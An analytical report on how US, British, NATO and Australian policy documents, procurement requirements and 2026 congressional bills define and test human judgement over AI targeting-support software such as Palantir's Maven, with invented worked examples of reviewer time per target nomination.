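# How military requirements documents encode human judgement in AI targeting support

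## What targeting-support AI does and the documents by which it is bought

Targeting-support AI is software that detects, identifies, ranks or recommends targets, or proposes how to strike them, while a person formally decides. Armed forces use it because their drones, satellites and listening posts collect far more data than analysts can examine. They buy it much as they buy other equipment, through a series of official documents that set out what the military needs, what the supplier must deliver and how the buyer will know that it works. The best-known example of this software is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

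Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Critics mostly accept that a person approves each target but doubt what the approval amounts to. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, who fears that it could become "a mere formality". A staff officer can approve a target after studying the evidence for ten minutes or for two seconds. Which document requires that officer to do more than click to accept the software's recommendation?

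### From detection to strike

US forces choose targets in two ways. In deliberate targeting, staff build up a file on each target ahead of time and put it on a ranked list, which the commander approves, rejects or changes. In dynamic targeting they deal with targets that turn up too late for the list, sometimes within minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual of US targeting doctrine, breaks the dynamic kind into steps, which in plain terms run like this:

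1. Find: a sensor picks up something that may be a target.
2. Identify: staff point more sensors at it to confirm what and where it is, and follow it if it moves.
3. Check: staff compare it with the commander's objectives, the law of war, the list of things that forces may not strike, and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when and how forces may fight.
4. Choose a weapon: staff match an available aircraft, gun or missile to the effect they want, and estimate the harm to civilians.
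5. Approve: someone with the authority accepts the target and the chosen option.
6. Strike: the order goes to the unit that will fire.
7. Assess: analysts look at the result and may recommend another strike.

Checking and choosing usually take longest, and staff save time by running steps in parallel. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns that less time means less coordination, less thought about fuse settings or the direction of attack, and more risk to civilians and friendly troops. Even without AI, staff caught up in the daily rhythm can slide into "blind target servicing".

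The legal check also takes more than looking something up. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, staff who doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action presume that it is not. The United States recorded a reservation to that sentence, arguing that such a presumption might ignore "the realities of combat". Better image recognition cannot settle such a disagreement. Where a strike could harm civilians, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out a decision made "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", but they do not specify how much human thought must accompany a number.

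### One target in Maven

On 12 March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated at a Palantir conference how Maven handles this process. In Business Insider's account, repeated in Awesome Capital's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026), Stanley narrowed the potential targets to one car in a parking lot.

Targeting-support AI first detects objects. Computer-vision models find and label them in live satellite or drone video, and a yellow box appears around each on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The software does this on its own, but analysts remain responsible for validating its labels.

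The operator, meaning the person who works with the system's output, then acts with a "Left click, right click, left click", as Stanley is quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. The clicks move the detection into a "targeting workflow", Stanley's phrase in the longer transcript quoted by Bivens in *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile opinion piece. The written accounts leave it unclear whether the software had already flagged the car or the operator picked it out. The difference determines whether the operator is judging a nomination, a target that the system has put forward for approval or rejection, or making the first choice.

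The software then proposes courses of action. It ranks the units that could carry out the strike, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. In Stanley's example, the best asset was a heavy machine gun on a Stryker armoured vehicle. A person acts again at two points, first selecting an option and then ordering the strike, which Stanley calls "actioning that target". The user can then watch the result through the same system.

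The accounts of the demonstration omit several elements found in the middle of the doctrinal process. They mention no comparison with a no-strike list, no estimate of civilian harm, no lawyer and no separate commander. This doesn't show that US forces skip these things. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the video, an "extended Palantir commercial", left out much of what the system does, and staff may make the checks elsewhere in Maven or outside it. The demonstration does show that the software can take a target from detection to order in a few clicks, so any points where staff must stop have to be specified in writing.

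None of this makes Maven an autonomous weapon, which would select and strike targets without a further human decision once a person had activated it. Maven recommends options, and according to public accounts nothing fires until a person has chosen one and given an order. A person therefore formally decides, but an operator who immediately accepts every recommendation effectively leaves the choice of target to the software. Palantir's head of UK and European operations told the BBC that a human always makes the ultimate decision, and added, "That's the current setup," a remark Bivens notes with suspicion. A customer can change that setup, which is a good reason to look for the document that specifies it.

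### The chain of documents

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides a typical military purchase into six phases: (1) assessing operational requirements, (2) specifying technical requirements, (3) exploring suppliers and inviting tenders, (4) evaluating, negotiating and selecting, (5) managing the contract and delivery, and (6) review. The policy directive comes before these phases, and the rules of engagement fall outside them because commanders issue those rules for an operation, not for a product.

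| Document | Phase | What it can settle about the operator | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy directive | Before 1 | The general duty. US weapon systems, for instance, must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". | The full text |
| Requirements document | 1–2 | What the system must do and how well. It can set a threshold, the lowest measured performance that meets the requirement, for operator and software together. | Little or nothing |
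| Concept of employment | 1–2, revised until use | How, by whom and under what conditions forces will use the system. | Little or nothing |
| Solicitation and statement of work | 3 | What bidders must offer, and which tasks the winner must perform, such as training or trials with users. | Often the notice, less often the annexes |
| Contract | 4–5 | What the supplier must deliver and prove, and which uses the parties permit. | The supplier and the value, seldom all the terms |
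| Test plan | 5 | Whether testers measure how well operators catch errors, or only how well the software detects objects. | Summaries at best |
| Acceptance or release decision | 5 | Which conditions the buyer insists on before taking delivery or allowing use. | Little or nothing |
| Rules of engagement | Outside the cycle | When forces may strike, and who may authorise it. | Little or nothing, since most are classified |

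The review phase should feed lessons from use back into the first phase in the table. The second phase matters most for the operator. Goussac and Boulanin want militaries to write "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before they invite tenders, and to include the principles of responsible use in them. If the requirements document does not include a duty to check recommendations, the contract may give the supplier no reason to support that check, and the testers may never measure it.

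With AI, the phases often don't happen in order. Goussac and Boulanin observe that they run at the same time and repeat, and that a supplier who sells AI as a service keeps changing the product after delivery. Stanley described Maven as "software-as-a-service". Maven's paperwork also came late. Several commands were already using the system in real conflicts when Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered on 9 March 2026, nine days into the US war with Iran, that it become a program of record. A program of record is an acquisition programme with its own budget line, office and formal oversight. Feinberg wrote that the change would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards".

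In *Written Statement for the Record*, submitted to Congress in May 2026, Stanley (2026) argued that the traditional process kept troops at a distance from developers and too often produced tools that were obsolete on arrival. Maven's engineers instead sat with the people who would use the software, studied how they worked, and built tools that "amplify human judgment". An engineer who has watched a tired analyst switch between eight screens may well know more about the operator's needs than someone writing a specification. But the testimony gives figures only for speed. It reports that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds" and that the time needed to synchronise targeting fell "from weeks to hours", but it includes no figures that would show a legislator whether operators now catch more errors or fewer. A written requirement would at least specify a figure that someone could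 ask for.

Outsiders cannot easily find out whether such a requirement exists. Even doctrine, the most general layer, is only partly public. The 2018 joint manual is in the Pentagon's freedom-of-information reading room. However, the U.S. Air Force refers readers to a copy of the joint doctrine that only holders of a military access card can open, and to a classified instruction on sensitive targets. The detailed procedures that the services share, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), are marked "Restricted Distribution". Britain does publish the NATO doctrine, including the American reservations.

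Even less is public closer to the product. Reporters obtained Feinberg's memo, but the Pentagon declined to answer their questions about the transition, citing operational security. CSIS had to rely partly on unpublished Palantir documentation to explain what Maven does. Goussac and Boulanin interviewed procurement officials and held a closed workshop, but still found it difficult to establish how states apply their commitments on responsible AI to their purchases. The absence of a published requirement is therefore weak evidence of whether one exists.

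### Five parts of the operator's role

For approval to involve human judgement, the documents have to ensure that the operator has information, time, competence, authority to refuse, and a record of the decision.

Information means the evidence behind a nomination, including any evidence against it. In deliberate targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect a target file to contain the analysis of the target, the weapons that could affect it, the estimated harm to civilians and the likely losses on the way to the target. They also expect planners to receive the reasoning behind the choice. A yellow box on a video feed shows none of this by itself. The version of Maven used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and the requirement has to specify which of that data appears beside the box.

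CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, and two figures in its explainer allow outsiders only a rough check. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that staff used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software took over all the gathering, a staff of 2,000 could shrink to 60 without reducing the hours spent on analysis. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq-war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Cukor was speaking loosely, and the two cells may not have done identical work. But on these numbers, the reduction in staff is too large to have come from data gathering alone, so some of the human analysis was also either passed to the software or dropped.

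Wartime strike figures are also of little help in assessing oversight. Stanley has said that US forces using Maven struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days (Breaking Defense, 2026). That is about 340 a day, but the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many reviewers there were and how many minutes each had.

An operator with enough evidence and enough time still has to know when the software tends to be wrong. According to an Army data literacy guide quoted by Business Insider, staff need a "cursory understanding" of how Maven functions, and on that basis should "fully appreciate" its capabilities and limitations. A cursory understanding may be enough to work the menus, but it is unlikely to be enough to recognise the conditions in which a detection model confuses one kind of vehicle with another. A requirement for competence would have to name such conditions and make the operator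 practise on them.

On paper, the commander has the authority to refuse and may decline a target or change the plan. It is less clear whether the operator does, because U.S. Air Force doctrine lets commanders delegate the authority to engage to a section chief or an aircrew. The person at the screen may hold that authority or may only be preparing the decision for someone who does. In the accounts of Stanley's demonstration, every click moves the target forward. A requirements document could require that rejecting a nomination take no more effort than accepting it, and a concept of employment could name who may stop a strike and what happens when they do.

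The record lets anyone examine the other four afterwards. It shows who approved, what evidence was on the screen, which version of the software produced the recommendation, how long the review lasted, and why the operator agreed or refused. Without it, an investigator cannot tell a ten-minute approval from a two-second one. Logging clicks costs a software company very little, but the buyer has to specify in the requirement and the contract whether the supplier must keep the log, for how long, and who outside the unit may read it.

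## What the policies say about human judgement, and which systems they cover

The best-known American rule on the human role in using force applies to weapons. It is a single sentence in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. In the department's news item from that day, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) described the core as unchanged. The directive binds every part of the department, including the services that buy weapons and the commands that use them, but it is much less certain whether it binds anyone who buys software like Maven.

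### The human-judgement clause

Paragraph 1.2.a requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be "designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force. Semi-autonomous weapons, unlike autonomous ones, engage only targets that an operator has selected.

This rule applies to designers, so a weapon complies if its design leaves people room to exercise judgement, even if nobody exercises any on a particular occasion. The policy's next paragraph requires those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

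The clause also mentions commanders and operators together without dividing the work between them. A commander might make every decision while planning the mission and leave the operator only to press a button. Judgement over the use of force is also broader than judgement about a target. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic defence against incoming missiles has judged that force is justified without looking at any single missile. The glossary defines "operating state" and "state transition matrix" but not "appropriate" or "human judgment".

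### The duties attached to the clause

The directive is more concrete about testing, screens and training. Weapon systems must go through realistic tests, both during development and with real users. The tests have to give enough confidence that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, that it finishes an engagement within the time and area the commander intended (or else stops or asks for more input), and that it rarely fails badly. These aims all concern the weapon's behaviour, and none covers how well the operator spots wrong targets.

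Similarly, the interface must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will take, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface could meet all these requirements and still present a target as a yellow box with no evidence for or against it. A separate paragraph requires technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can see into, audit and explain, which could equally mean the person at the screen or an engineer at the programme office.

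Of the five things an operator needs (information, time, competence, authority to refuse and a record), the directive gives the most attention to competence. The military services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and procedures, so that they can exercise appropriate judgement, and must periodically review whether operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions. The directive barely addresses time. It doesn't set a minimum for how long a person should have to consider a target, or instruct anyone to work one out. It also doesn't require a log of who approved what, on which evidence.

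The strictest procedure applies only to autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development begins. They check that the design has what commanders and operators will need to exercise appropriate judgement, given how the military plans to use the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the standard is higher because someone must have demonstrated that the interface, doctrine and training allow that judgement. This is the only point in the directive where named officials must examine evidence and decide what "appropriate" means for a particular system.

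Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode meant for autonomous operation, as are certain non-lethal systems and certain defensive systems that engage objects such as incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. For an exempt weapon, the Pentagon's acquisition rules are supposed to require a written finding that the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. In cases of "urgent military need" the deputy secretary can waive the review, but the waiver provision does not cover the human-judgement clause. The AI-law database AGORA includes *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, whose title, "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09", indicates that Congress has taken an interest in these waivers.

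### Whether software that recommends targets is a weapon system

Everything above is subject to a list of exclusions near the front of the Department of Defense directive. The last item excludes "Autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems," and an earlier one excludes unarmed platforms. So an unarmed surveillance drone falls outside the directive, and the software that labels its video seems to as well.

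The directive also names most of what targeting-support AI does. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system covers systems that use autonomy for identifying potential targets, "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets", provided that an operator keeps control over which targets to engage. The passage describes functions *of a weapon system*, so it doesn't establish that Maven is covered, although it would seem to if read alone. The duties apply when a model on the gunner's computer in an armoured vehicle finds and ranks targets, but on the ordinary reading they don't apply when the same model runs on a server for staff officers who then radio an order to the vehicle.

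The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system". The dictionary has long defined it as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel needed for self-sufficiency. That definition could be read to include targeting software, because a missile battery can do little without target data and the software that supplies the data may count as "related equipment". But Maven serves many weapons at once, as well as many users who have no weapon, and most of those weapons can receive targets by other means. The case for excluding the software seems stronger when it stands alone, and weakens with each digital link between the software and a weapon.

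| Arrangement | Likely status under the 2023 text | What follows for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Software ranks targets, and staff pass the order on by voice or through a separate system | Outside the directive | None of its duties |
| A vehicle's own fire-control computer finds and ranks targets, and the gunner picks one | Semi-autonomous weapon system | The clause, testing, interface rules, operator certification, legal review, and a written finding that senior review is unnecessary |
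| Staff software sends an approved target straight to a weapon, which engages only what a person has selected | Arguable: semi-autonomous if the linked whole is one weapon system | The same duties as for the vehicle, or none |
| The same link, with a mode in which the software selects targets and sets off the weapon without a person | Autonomous weapon system | All of the above duties, with senior approval before development and before fielding in place of the exemption finding, unless an exemption or waiver applies |

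The third arrangement matters most for Maven. In the March 2026 demonstration, the best option was a machine gun on a Stryker vehicle, and the user ordered the strike from the same screen. If a crew received that order and aimed the gun themselves, Maven looks like a staff tool, because a second group of people acted between the software and the shot. If the order had gone directly into a weapon's guidance, the case for treating Maven and the weapon as one weapon system would be strong. The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly ruled on whether Maven is a staff tool or part of a weapon system.

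The fourth arrangement addresses the worry about suppliers who describe human approval as "the current setup". The exemption from senior review lasts only while the system has no intended autonomous mode, and combatant commanders need approval to modify an exempt system to work in such a mode. These rules would therefore cover a software update that removed the approval click from a linked system, but not one that kept the click and cut the reviewer's time from five minutes to five seconds.

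The directive's glossary defines an operator as someone "who operates a platform or weapon system". A Maven user on a headquarters staff may not be an operator under this definition, in which case the services would have no duty under the directive to certify that user's training. Where a weapon system is involved, the operator has to select an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A general class, such as one model of tank, is not specific enough. But the directive leaves open what a person must do for a target to count as "selected", so an operator could select one by accepting the software's suggestion without reading it.

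Specialists disagree about how to close the gap. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article on an American law and security site, says it is unclear how to classify AI agents that digest incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. It recommends an update that sorts such uses into categories. It also describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. A person chose the formation as the target, but it is uncertain whether that choice still covers a lone tank hiding in a wood. A headquarters has much the same problem when it approves a long list of target nominations in the morning and strikes the last of them at night.

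CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that the directive already defines an autonomous weapon by its function. The definition covers anything that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which software that commands munitions could do as well as any drone. The paper argues that in practice readers consider only the flying hardware, so the Pentagon should add the software to the definition explicitly. This change would cover a future version of Maven that assigns targets to weapons by itself. It would do less about the current version, which waits for a person's approval and so does not act "without further intervention by a human operator". To cover software that only makes recommendations, the Pentagon would also have to widen the semi-autonomous category or create a new one.

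A buyer of stand-alone targeting software still has some obligations. The law of war applies to every strike, whatever the software. The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles, adopted in February 2020 and reprinted in the directive, apply to the department's AI in general. The first principle requires personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing, deploying and using AI. It shares the vague word "appropriate" with the directive's clause but is less exact, because it concerns judgement about AI rather than about force. If a staff tool falls outside the directive, no senior reviewers will tell its buyer that the judgement is inadequate.

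### "Always in the loop"

A human is usually said to be "in the loop" when a system cannot strike until a person agrees, and "on the loop" when the system can strike on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Neither phrase appears in Directive 3000.09. Its approval procedure is for weapons that select and engage targets with no further human decision, and some automatic defences do not need that approval. A weapon with nobody in the loop can comply with the directive if the people responsible for it could exercise whatever judgement was appropriate beforehand.

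In June 2026 a Defense Department official gave a different account in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS. The official said that under department policy a human is "always in the loop" whenever the military makes a "critical" operational decision. The official also cited Directive 3000.09 for the position that a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities, but the directive's 2023 text does not contain that position.

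The official may have been describing practice. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon that chooses its own targets, though it notes that the department has never directly denied it. Or the statement may depend on the word "critical". If switching on a ship's missile defence is the "critical" decision, then a human made it, and the "loop" includes someone who acts once at the start. Either way, the statement is a poor basis for buying anything, because an official can withdraw or reinterpret a remark to a reporter at any time, and no supplier has to build to it. It also sets a very low bar for targeting-support AI, since an officer who approves a nomination in two seconds is in the loop.

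### Elastic wording and its critics

The vagueness is deliberate. In a 2016 statement that Just Security summarises, the US Mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon's function, the environment in which it operates, the time available and the ways the system might fail. If a fixed rule required a person to examine every target for at least two minutes, a ship under missile attack could sink before its crew was allowed to respond, yet two minutes would be far too short to assess an apartment building that might have families inside.

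Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive at the Pentagon in 2022, told NOTUS that his team drafted it to adapt to new technologies. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told the same outlet that lawmakers will write a policy and find six months later that innovation has outdated it. The flexible wording also places responsibility on the people who know the situation. Because there is no numerical standard, a commander cannot argue that the software met one. The official quoted by NOTUS said responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

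The objection is that the standard is too broad to exclude anything. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the requirement of appropriate judgement "has lacked a clear definition". Just Security, which is content with much of the directive, attributes much of the confusion to this phrase and warns that imprecise language can impair decisions within the military as well as public debate. If a version of Maven gave an officer four seconds per nomination, a critic could call that inappropriate, and the programme office could reply that the tempo of the war required it. Nothing in the clause would settle the dispute, and it is hard to think of a figure that would.

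Both sides have a point, and they are closer than they look. A general rule can stay flexible if someone has to define what it means for each system before forces use it. Two minutes may be wrong as a rule for the whole department but sensible as a requirement for one tool used in deliberate targeting. Senior review forces officials to settle that meaning for autonomous weapons, and the reviewers can refuse approval, so the claim that nobody can fail the standard is too strong for those weapons. For a semi-autonomous weapon, the only document specific to the review is the finding that senior officials don't need to review it. Software outside the directive has no such document. The word "appropriate" does the most harm where no one has to define it, and on present public evidence that includes most targeting-support AI. Horowitz sees room for a firmer rule. He told NOTUS that a law enshrining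 the human's central place in decisions about force is "a great example of a place where Congress could make a difference".

### Britain, NATO and Australia

British policy covers more than weapons. Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to AI across the department, including software that only advises. Its first part is binding direction rather than guidance, and it implements five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, beginning with "human-centricity". On weapons, the ministry's 2022 policy rejects systems that would operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase as open to interpretation as the American one.

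British and American policies differ in procedure. British defence organisations have to appoint a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI, and project teams have to assess a system's ethical risks and manage them throughout its life. A British official who buys software to rank targets therefore needs an assessment on file and a named person to answer for it. If an American official buys the same software, it falls outside the scope of Directive 3000.09, but the 2020 principles still apply. British policy sets no minimum review time and no error rate for the operator and software together, so an assessor has to decide what adequate human involvement means for each tool. This is weaker than a threshold, but it leaves an assessment that a later reviewer can ask to see.

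NATO's wording on human judgement comes from its AI strategy of October 2021, which commits the allies to six principles of responsible use. One calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", in almost the same words as the Pentagon's principle of the year before. Another calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to switch a system off. The principles cover AI applications generally, including software that makes recommendations. But they are commitments between governments, so they bind a procurement official in a member state only once that state has turned them into a national rule. They also include no form for the official to complete or test to run. They apply more directly to NATO's own agencies, which matters because the alliance bought its own version of Maven in 2025.

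Australia has described human control as a property of the whole military organisation. Its 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons set out a "system of control", running from design and legal review through training and the targeting process to the rules of engagement and assessment after a strike. An advantage for targeting-support AI is that the approval click is only one control among many and doesn't have to be sufficient by itself. A weakness is that people at each stage can leave responsibility to the next. Officials comply by following the ordinary procedure at each stage, and the paper adds no separate duty to show that the person at the screen can catch an error.

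*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, released by Australia's defence science organisation in 2021, offers a more practical idea. It proposes that contractors on riskier projects write a legal and ethical assurance plan and submit it to the customer. If a contract included such a plan, the official could require the supplier to deliver it. The report is advice from researchers, not government policy.

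Many campaigners and some governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 introduced into the debate in 2013. Just Security finds it as ambiguous as the American wording, a fair criticism of the phrase on its own. Its advocates have since specified some elements: predictable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to judge and intervene in time, and a person who is accountable. Those elements come closer to what an operator needs than anything in the human-judgement clause. "Control" also suggests a power that lasts while the weapon acts, whereas someone can exercise "judgment" entirely in advance. But no treaty in force makes the phrase binding on military buyers.

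### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders can still read only the 2023 version. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued an update without releasing it.

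The order contains little about what the update should do for the operator. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and for consistency with the memorandum's general policy, part of which concerns suppliers' contracts. The memorandum never uses the words "human judgment" and uses "human oversight" only once, in a passage on competitors who have too little regard for it. It requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. Maven could easily meet that definition even if its users approved every nomination without reading it.

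Two other parts of the memorandum could matter more for software that only makes recommendations. Within the same 90 days, officials were to issue a policy on the use of AI across national security systems, which need not be weapons. A classified annex was also due. If the government decides to regulate targeting-support AI, it may do so in either document, though the public would not see any rules placed in the annex.

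Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on 12 June about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. About a week later he had received no reply, according to NOTUS. Horowitz was less worried, trusting the military to want weapons that work reliably. That incentive is real, but it protects the operator's role only to the extent that the military regards a careless approval as a malfunction.

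### The bills in Congress

Congress has been drafting its own rules in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that this version would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive requires a design to allow judgement, whereas this bill would require the department to make sure people exercise it, and an investigator could ask whether they had.

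The committee also said that systems must let operators supervise them and intervene or end an engagement, give controllers adequate monitoring data, have a fail-safe way back to manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would supply much of the record missing from the 2023 directive, though a log of the software's logic would not include the officer's reasons. The Arms Control Association summarises the provisions on autonomous weapons and on military AI together, so it is unclear from its account whether a planning tool would need all these features.

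Another provision clearly reaches beyond weapons. According to NOTUS, the Senate bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This would place targeting-support AI such as Maven, which is meant for planning, under a legal duty whether or not it belonged to a weapon system. But NOTUS also notes that the bill doesn't specify what that judgement would involve. The provision would close the gap in scope but keep the undefined word "appropriate", so a programme office could still defend four seconds per nomination.

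The House markup would instead have the Pentagon establish or revise guidelines for AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The plan names target development, the matching of weapons to targets, and engagement recommendations. It fits targeting-support AI more closely than any other American text described here, but it only requires that guidelines be written, and the Pentagon would decide how strict they are.

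Individual members of Congress have proposed other wordings. One stand-alone bill would extend the human-judgement duty to any "artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, buys or operates, which would make the question of what counts as a weapon irrelevant. A second bill keeps the focus on weapons but defines an autonomous weapon system more broadly, as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by itself. Because the bill uses "or" where the directive uses "and", a weapon that only detected targets on its own would qualify, and many weapons that the Pentagon now treats as semi-autonomous would change category. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed a review of risks from systems capable of "selecting, recommending, or engaging targets without meaningful human control or appropriate human judgment". It left reviewers to decide whether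 the two rival phrases, "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment", differ in meaning.

None of these provisions appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats opposed it over the war in Iran, and the House also arranged to attach a disputed voting law to it. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before, and on 23 July the Senate withdrew the sponsors' motion to take up that version, according to the tracking service BillTrack50 (2026).

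On 18 September the watchdog group POGO expected House and Senate negotiators to start reconciling the bills, possibly using the Senate committee's text without a full Senate vote. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, was still urging Congress to include AI guardrails on 22 October. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, was still calling for the bill's passage on 17 November, with export rules for AI chips in mind. In December the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed the House texts but no agreed version.

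## How a policy sentence becomes a requirement that can be tested

Testers cannot measure whether human judgement was "appropriate". Before the Pentagon can pay a supplier to support that judgement, or reject software that doesn't, someone has to replace the word with a statement that a trial could prove false. That statement belongs in the requirements document, but it can follow every rule of form and still achieve very little.

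### The parts of a requirement

A good requirement specifies who acts, what they do, under which conditions, to what threshold, and how to verify it. "The radio shall have good range" omits almost all of this. A complete version would be "A soldier with two hours' training shall reach another radio 10 km away in wooded hills, in at least 95 of 100 attempts, in a field trial." The buyer and the supplier can then agree on whether the radio passed, even if relations between them are poor.

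A requirement for targeting-support AI might read, "The operator shall approve each target." It has the right parts: an actor (the operator), an action (approval), a condition (every target) and an implied threshold (100%). Testers can check it by matching the list of strikes against the list of approvals. But software would pass even if its users approved every nomination in two seconds with the evidence window closed.

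The main problem is the verb "approve", which requires one possible result of a check without requiring the check itself. Read literally, the sentence even puts an operator who rejects a bad nomination in breach. The other words are vague too. "The operator" may be the person who prepared the nomination, who is badly placed to find fault with it. "Each target" may be a list of 80 buildings that someone approves with one click. And because the sentence doesn't specify conditions, the supplier can demonstrate compliance on a quiet morning with 20 nominations and a rested crew.

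A stronger version would require a trained reviewer, other than the person who prepared the nomination, to examine listed evidence and then approve, reject or defer that one target. It would also state the workload and the number of reviewers. Staffing has to be a condition that the military commits to meeting, because a supplier can't control how many people a headquarters puts on shift.

### Ten minutes per nomination: an invented example

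Suppose, using invented figures, that a headquarters requires ten minutes of independent checking for each nomination and its software produces 600 nominations a day. The checking would take 100 hours a day, enough to occupy ten reviewers for ten hours each. Three reviewers working the same hours would have three minutes per nomination.

The general rule is simple:

minutes per nomination = reviewers × checking hours each × 60 ÷ nominations

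Different people control these quantities, and they may never meet. A personnel branch decides how many reviewers there are. An engineer can increase the number of nominations by lowering the confidence score at which the software nominates a target. If that change doubles the daily total to 1,200, the ten reviewers have five minutes for each nomination, although nobody has changed a rule about human judgement.

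Testing a requirement only against the daily average would also miss the busy hours. If the ten reviewers work in shifts around the clock, only about four are on duty at any moment. If 200 nominations arrive within two hours, those four have 480 minutes between them, or less than two and a half minutes per nomination.

A headquarters with three reviewers can find seven more people, limit the software to 180 nominations a day, or accept three-minute checks. Without a written requirement, it will probably end up with three-minute checks, because that option doesn't require anyone to make a decision. Requiring the software to hold nominations until a reviewer has time to check them would make the shortage visible, since 420 nominations would be waiting at the end of the first day. Commanders would dislike that, sometimes with good reason, because one of the 420 might be a rocket launcher about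 to fire. The requirement therefore needs an exception that lets a named commander shorten the check for a particular target and record why.

A ten-minute minimum gives a reviewer time to check a file carefully, but the reviewer can open the file and wait for the approval button to unlock without reading it. Other requirements have to make careful checking likely.

### Requirements for the five parts of the operator's role

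The requirements below, also invented, take the five parts in turn. They suit deliberate targeting, where staff usually have hours or days.

| Part | Requirement | How someone shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Before the approval button works, the screen shall show every source behind the nomination, the age of each, and any record from the past 24 hours that labels the same object differently. | Testers compare the screen with the stored data for 200 nominations. None may lack a source or a conflicting record. |
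| Time | With ten trained reviewers and 600 nominations a day, each nomination shall receive at least ten minutes from a reviewer who did not prepare it. If reviewers fall behind, the software shall hold the rest. | A trial of several days, with nominations arriving as unevenly as in a recorded exercise. |
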